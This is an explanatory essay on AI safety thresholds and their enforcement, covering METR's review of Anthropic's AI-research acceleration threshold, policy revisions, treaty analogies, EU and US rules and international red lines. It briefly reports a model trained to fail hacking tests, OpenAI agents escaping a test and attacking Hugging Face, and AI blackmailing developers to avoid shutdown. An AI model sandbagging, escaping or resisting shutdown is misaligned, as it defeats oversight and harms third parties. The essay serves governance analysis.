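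A missed alarm could do far more harm than a false one, which is a good reason to warn early, as long as the first response is modest. A doubtful result justifies an extra week of testing more easily than it justifies a ban. A more precise test reduces both errors. If the standard deviation were 5 points, setting the warning at 90 would keep the rate of each error to about 2%.

The margin also has to allow for progress between tests. If an ability doubles every four months, and it takes four months to test a model and respond, the warning has to come by the time the ability reaches half the limit.

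A measure can also become less informative once people have a reason to influence it, a problem that economists call Goodhart's law. A company that needs expensive safeguards when its model passes 80 of 100 hacking tasks could train the model to fail those tasks. The score would fall, but the model might still be able to break into a real network. The company could also lower the score without cheating, by choosing whichever of several reasonable tests gives the lowest result. Keeping test questions secret, using several independent measures, and having outsiders choose the tests all make the score harder to influence.

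### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic has set itself a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The concern is that automated research might compress many years of progress into months (METR, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, 2025). According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if the increase plausibly comes from AI rather than from other inputs such as more computing power.

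Anthropic's own evidence had been weak. Its February 2026 risk report relied on a small survey of staff, and METR (2026) found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk from automated research was very low.

People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, although they thought the tools made them faster. AI has improved a great deal since then, but the trial has become difficult to repeat. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that some programmers refused to take part or held back the tasks that AI would speed up most.

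METR then examined the company from the inside between 12 August and 29 October 2026, with its evaluators doing about as much work as two and a half full-time employees. They interviewed about 15 of the company's employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models for the work.

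Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models. Midway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence for this is an index that combines many test scores.

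| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

These figures put Anthropic close to its threshold but do not show whether it had crossed it. The index also covers mostly tasks with clear answers, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

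The second condition of the threshold is about what caused the faster progress. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not responsible, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace of progress has doubled, AI alone would have made it about 1.7 times as fast if the causes multiply, or 1.8 times if they add. That would fall short of a threshold that required AI alone to double the pace. In Cotra's reading, AI only has to be a plausible cause of the doubling, so Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

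Cotra also estimated how much faster the researchers would have to work to double the overall pace of progress. Progress depends on computing power as well as on better algorithms, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, labour would have to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Because discoveries also get harder, Cotra settled on about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times, which is close to Cotra's estimate, but this is the kind of self-report that misled the programmers in 2025.

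An alarm may have been missed before METR published its estimate. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version said it was plausible that the company had exceeded that factor, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. That threshold was exactly 2, with no margin below it, and Anthropic said "not yet" when the data could not settle whether it had been crossed.

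Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of what might slow research down. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material.

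Anthropic's stated reason for withholding the information was that it "could accelerate other AI developers". The concern is reasonable, because a report about the danger of faster AI research should not speed up that research. But a company could give the same reason for hiding evidence that embarrassed it, and readers couldn't tell whether the stated reason was the real one.

The redactions matter most for METR's claim that AI caused most of Anthropic's speedup, because readers can see some of the evidence that Anthropic sped up but not METR's reasons for crediting AI. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team might have read it differently. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) still relied on the claim in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, using METR's figures when they made their forecasts much earlier. In August the most bullish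 of them gave even odds that AI would be able to replace the best human AI researchers before 2029. In November all of them thought this would probably happen in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed down.

Readers therefore have to trust METR, which depends on companies for access. Bot Mutiny reports METR's own warning that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. One team member had also declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

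Public information alone would have been a poor substitute for the company's internal data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once and then returned to its old pace. The internal models made that hard to believe. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which would let people who don't depend on the company's goodwill read the full evidence. A second team of evaluators could study the same data in confidence and publish its own estimate.

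## What happens when a limit is crossed

What happens after a limit is crossed depends on what people promised beforehand and whether anyone can hold them to it. When inspectors find that an American bridge has become too weak for its traffic, the owner must post a new weight limit by a fixed deadline. Few limits on catastrophic risk come with such a rule. METR's assessment put Anthropic close to its own threshold, but METR had no power to make the company act.

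### From disclosure to sanctions

Suppose tests show that a company's new model can break into an ordinary business's network by itself, and the company had promised not to release such a model without strong safeguards. The mildest response is to disclose the result to a regulator or the public, which lets other people prepare but doesn't make the model less dangerous. The company can also run further tests if the result is doubtful, or add safeguards such as identity checks if it is clear. Safeguards reduce the danger and keep most of the benefit. If they don't work well enough, the company can pause by holding back the release or stopping work on the next model. The strongest response to the model itself is to prohibit anyone from building or using it.

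The milder steps, such as testing and reporting, suit uncertain evidence because they are easy to reverse, but a company can continue them forever. A deadline prevents this by requiring the company to pause if it has not shown by a certain date that the model is within the limit. The pause also needs a stated condition for ending, or the company may resume when it loses patience.

Liability and sanctions target whoever broke the limit. A liable company pays for the harm it causes, whereas a sanction, such as a fine or a trade ban, can apply before anyone has suffered harm. Liability works poorly for the largest risks. If a company worth $100 billion takes a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected damage is $10 billion. The company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $1 billion. If taking the risk would earn it $2 billion, even full liability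 won't deter it. No court would exist after human extinction, so the penalty for risking it has to apply when the limit is broken.

### Why parties break a limit they share

Suppose five AI companies agree not to train models above a certain level of ability. A company that breaks the agreement makes an extra $2 billion in profit and adds $10 billion to the world's expected losses, but it bears only $0.1 billion of those losses, so it gains $1.9 billion overall. The other four face the same choice. If all five break the agreement, the world's expected losses rise by $50 billion, and much of the extra profit may disappear, since it came from being ahead of the others.

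A company will keep to the limit out of self-interest if

q × F > b − h,

where q is the chance that someone detects a breach, F is the penalty, b is the gain from the breach and h is the company's own share of the harm. If inspectors would detect half of all breaches, the penalty in this example has to exceed $3.8 billion. If they would detect only a tenth, it has to exceed $19 billion.

Some companies are willing to keep to the limit but break it because they expect their rivals to. Penalties alone don't solve this. Companies that comply also need convincing evidence that their rivals are complying, so they must trust the inspectors and hear the results quickly.

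A party can also avoid a breach by redefining the limit. There may be good reasons to do this, because the first version of a limit is often crude and people learn more about the danger as they approach it. But they also learn how much they will have to give up to stay within the limit. A change deserves more suspicion if it comes shortly before a breach, loosens the limit, and needs approval only from the party that the limit binds.

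### The ozone treaty and the 1.5°C goal

Governments have largely stayed within one global environmental limit and are close to breaking another. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they agreed to cut production of CFCs, chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. The first version required a cut of only about half by the end of the 1990s. As the evidence grew stronger and substitutes improved, governments tightened this to a complete phase-out, by 1996 in rich countries. Every country has joined, and production of the chemicals the treaty controls has fallen by about 99%. Ozone is now one of only two planetary boundaries that humanity is still within.

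A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that the treaty would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country had cut them. In the formula above, h was far larger than b for the United States, the biggest producer, so it needed no penalty to comply.

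The treaty gave other countries reasons to join. Members could not trade in CFCs with countries outside it, so a country that stayed out lost suppliers and customers. Poorer countries got ten extra years and money to convert their factories. When Russia admitted in 1995 that it would miss its deadline, the other members limited its exports and helped pay to close its plants.

Monitoring has also exposed cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one of the chemicals, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Researchers used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions had fallen back by 2019. Detection took about six years, even though CFC-11 stays in the air for decades and anyone with the right instruments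 can measure it there.

The world is doing much worse at meeting the 1.5°C goal. According to the World Meteorological Organization, 2024 was about 1.55°C warmer than the late nineteenth century, and 2025 about 1.44°C. The goal refers to an average over about two decades, so one hot year doesn't breach it, but the UN Environment Programme expects that average to pass 1.5°C within the next decade. In late 2025 it estimated that warming this century would reach 2.3 to 2.5°C if countries carried out their pledges in full, and 2.8°C under existing policies.

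Under the Paris Agreement, each country chooses its own pledge and faces no penalty for missing it. Under the earlier Kyoto Protocol, a country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30%. Canada, which was far above its target, announced in 2011 that it was leaving. The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time in January 2026. A penalty has little force if a country can escape it by withdrawing, which is why the ozone treaty's ban on trade with outsiders mattered.

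In a July 2025 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, made the climate goal somewhat firmer in law. It treated 1.5°C as the main temperature goal of the Paris Agreement and held that each country's pledge must reflect its highest possible ambition. A country that fails in its duties, including by failing to regulate its companies, may have to compensate the countries it harms. Those countries would have to show a sufficiently direct link between its conduct and their losses. The opinion is not binding, but lawyers can cite it in national courts.

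The table compares the two cases with advanced AI.

| | Ozone | Climate | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a breach | Reliable but sometimes slow | Reliable for most emissions | Difficult, even with access to the developer |
| Who has to change | A few chemical companies | Almost everyone | A few developers |
| Substitutes | Ready within a few years | Good for electricity and cars, weaker for steel and aviation | None with the same abilities |
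| Gain from exceeding the limit | Small | Large | Very large |
| Cost of staying outside | Loss of trade | None under the treaty | No treaty yet |

The main differences between the limit that held and the one that is failing are the cost of compliance, the number of people who had to change, and the penalty for staying out. Measurement doesn't explain the different outcomes, since governments can estimate carbon emissions too. The cost and the penalty can change. Solar power has become much cheaper, and since January 2026 importers of steel, cement and a few other goods into the EU owe a charge for the carbon emitted in making them.

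Substitutes can bring their own dangers. Some of the chemicals that replaced CFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so governments added them to the ozone treaty in 2016.

Only a few companies can build the most capable AI models, an important advantage that AI shares with CFCs. But AI companies gain much more from exceeding a limit than CFC producers did, and outsiders can't measure a breach by sampling the air, as they can with CFCs.

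### Anthropic's declaration that it had met its threshold

For now, most limits on AI are promises that companies make and interpret themselves. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety. This approach faced a test in November 2026, when Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

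The company had already weakened the commitment behind the threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) repeated its 2023 commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk "below acceptable levels". In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and stopped making this commitment unconditionally. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic now separates its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

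This is the problem of the five companies. The reasoning is sound up to a point, because a pause by one company may do little to reduce the total risk if its rivals carry on. But every company can reason the same way, and then none of them pauses. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it gave up the firmer promise before competition had made it impossible to keep.

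Anthropic has revised its thresholds several times as its models improved. In October 2024 it turned a threshold for AI that can copy itself and survive on its own into a "checkpoint" that leads to more tests instead of automatically requiring stricter safeguards. In May 2025, about a week before it first put its next security standard into effect, it dropped the requirement that the standard stop sophisticated insiders. It changed the threshold for AI research in April 2026 and again in July. Since the July change, the threshold isn't met if AI dramatically speeds up research but other factors slow it down, so that the overall pace of progress stays constant.

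The July change is reasonable for a threshold meant to catch runaway acceleration, though it makes the threshold harder to meet. Other revisions increased oversight. In April, for example, the company let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside its ordinary management, request external reviews of its risk reports.

Under the policy, Anthropic counts the rate of progress as having doubled if a single year brings the gain that normally takes two. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, a combined gain of 9 times. Two such years would give a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times, so progress would have doubled if one year brought an 81-fold gain.

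*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the company's account changed in its filings before selling shares to the public. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it admitted that this had happened before. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. A document dated 9 November said that the company's newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Both statements can be true because the first is about where the research is heading and the second is about a single model.

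Declaring the threshold met based on a forecast is a sensible form of early warning. Test scores improve only after the research behind them is finished, so waiting for them would delay the response. But a forecast is harder to check than a test score. Anthropic didn't say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when, and Zinner found no separate announcement.

The policy did not require a pause. It committed Anthropic to:

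- complete ambitious research projects on security
- log all critical AI development work, and use AI to search the logs for threats from both people and AI systems
- test its models systematically for harmful tendencies
- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the participants in its established public bounty programmes combined
- report on all of this, with at least one outside reviewer.

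Some of this work was already under way. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met its goal on 6 October, almost three months early, for testing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic promises to delay development in only two situations. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model past the threshold. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Neither applies in a close race against a company whose safety measures are weak or impossible to verify, which is probably when a delay would matter most. In other cases, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

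Outside review becomes compulsory when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out important information. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold. But Anthropic declared the threshold met because of models it expects to build, so it is unclear whether any of its current models counts. The company said in its filing that it was still evaluating the implications. On 2 December it still listed the July version of its policy as current.

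Anthropic also has strong financial reasons to keep going. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the company's core business plan as recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals otherwise. If that reading is right, Anthropic's business depends on the same development that the company treats as a danger in its threshold.

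Outside inspection would help with part of this problem. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to give evaluators from several independent organisations access comparable to that of its own risk teams. The evaluators would verify its safety practices and report incidents. This would raise q, the chance of detecting a breach, but F would stay close to zero unless a regulator or the public punished the company for what the evaluators found.

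### The EU's code of practice

European law adds a penalty but lets developers set most of the limit themselves. The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most capable general-purpose models, and a code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to comply. A company that signs the code must define in advance what it considers acceptable for each systemic risk it identifies. It normally does this with measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must justify these tiers and leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and failures of its safeguards.

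Under the code, a company may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable. If the risk is too high, or soon will be, the company has to add safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model, or hold back its release, and then assess the risk again. These requirements are much more specific than a promise to be careful, but the code sets no maximum probability of catastrophe, so two companies could choose very different limits and both follow it.

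The European Commission enforces the Act through its AI Office. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with annual sales of $60 billion could be fined at most $1.8 billion. In the example of the five companies, this would not quite deter a breach worth $1.9 billion, even if detection were certain. The Commission's power to restrict a model or take it off the European market may deter companies more strongly, because it removes some of the gain from a breach.

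Signing the code is voluntary, though the Act applies to everyone who sells these models in the EU. Meta refused to sign in 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. A company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The Commission can challenge a limit it finds too loose, but it first has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and the Act doesn't give a number.

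### Three proposals in the US Congress

American lawmakers disagree about whether the government should set the limit. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals as they stood on 4 December 2026, when none had become law. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
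|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who sets the limit | No binding federal standard | The regulator, by approving or refusing each model | The government, through safety standards |
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Who can block a model | The government | The government, by withholding approval | The Commerce Secretary |
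| Limits on the pace of progress | None | None | Possible |

The MONITOR Act puts the burden of proof on the developer, which may not release an advanced model without approval. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would have to intervene to stop a release. The difference matters most when the evidence about a model is unclear, because the MONITOR Act would keep the model off the market and the FRONTIER Act would probably let it be released.

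The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three whose testing clearly covers models that a company uses internally. This matters for automated research because a model can speed up the development of its successor without going on sale. The draft act would also let a federal AI centre, CAISI, require companies to keep the growth of their models' capabilities, or of the inputs to development, within stated limits. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

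The draft's main weakness is timing. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If an ability doubles every four months, it grows about 23-fold in that time. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This would give developers a reason to prevent smaller accidents, but liability deters less when the harm would exceed what a company can pay.

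The politics have shifted quickly. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original FRONTIER Act of July, which aimed to replace state rules with uniform national ones. None of the December proposals would override stronger state laws. But Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original bill, had not joined the revised one, and the SAFE AI Act had only one Republican backer. The White House was also acting without new legislation, through its SI Force, which told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

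Companies' support for regulation depends on its details. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes principles for AI legislation and writes that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back". But a month earlier, in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) criticised a leaked draft bill that Anthropic was circulating to lawmakers. Hashim judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now.

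### International red lines

A national law can't stop a developer in another country, so some campaigners want governments to agree on international red lines. In September 2025 more than 200 public figures, including Nobel laureates, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to reach an agreement with strong enforcement by the end of 2026. Within days the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI.

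The campaign gained support after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a speech that Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, gave on 7 September. Türk asked the countries that host AI developers or belong to their supply chains to agree on what AI must never do. He said that an AI that escapes its testing environment, or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off, is "too powerful". By that standard, OpenAI had crossed the line two months earlier. Governments would therefore have to forbid such events and also decide what a developer must do after one happens.

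On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) reports that France argued the subject belonged before the Council because AI makes expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain. Kratsios, speaking for the United States, replied that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China took the opposite position. The United States can veto any binding Council decision, so its objection rules out binding limits set by the Council for now. The United States and China reached a narrow deal on AI incidents, which suggests that they can cooperate on sharing information even though they disagree about common limits.

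A statement followed on 24 September on recursive self-improvement, which is among the most important subjects for a red line and one of the hardest to define. Chinese and Western scientists had proposed in 2024 that no AI should improve itself without explicit human approval. But developers already use AI to write code and run experiments, and a person could approve a whole year of such work with one signature. Anthropic, which has studied its own threshold for recursive self-improvement more closely than any outsider could, wrote in July that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A treaty would need a definition that rival governments interpret the same way.

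Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that in November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked the Security Council for common baselines for the most advanced AI systems, common methods of evaluating and verifying risks, and independent oversight. He also said that AI companies should be as accountable as the makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear technology. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) gives his deadline, which is almost a year after the one in the Global Call.

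Some lawyers think governments already have a duty to act. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, base this duty on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delay when the harm could be irreversible. The International Court of Justice's climate opinion makes their argument more plausible, because the court found that general international law requires countries to prevent serious environmental harm even apart from the climate treaties. But the court could rely on a broad scientific consensus, and Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that there is none on whether AI threatens human existence. Even if the duty exists, governments would still have to decide which AI abilities to forbid.

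The companies' main objection to slowing down alone is that their rivals would overtake them. This is a reason for an international limit, provided that inspectors can verify it. Governments might be able to enforce the limit through the supply chain that Türk mentioned. Developers need advanced chips, which only a few companies make, so governments could deny chips to any developer that refused inspection, much as the ozone treaty cut off trade with countries outside it. But much of the supply chain depends on American companies, so the plan would need the support of the US government, which has objected most strongly.
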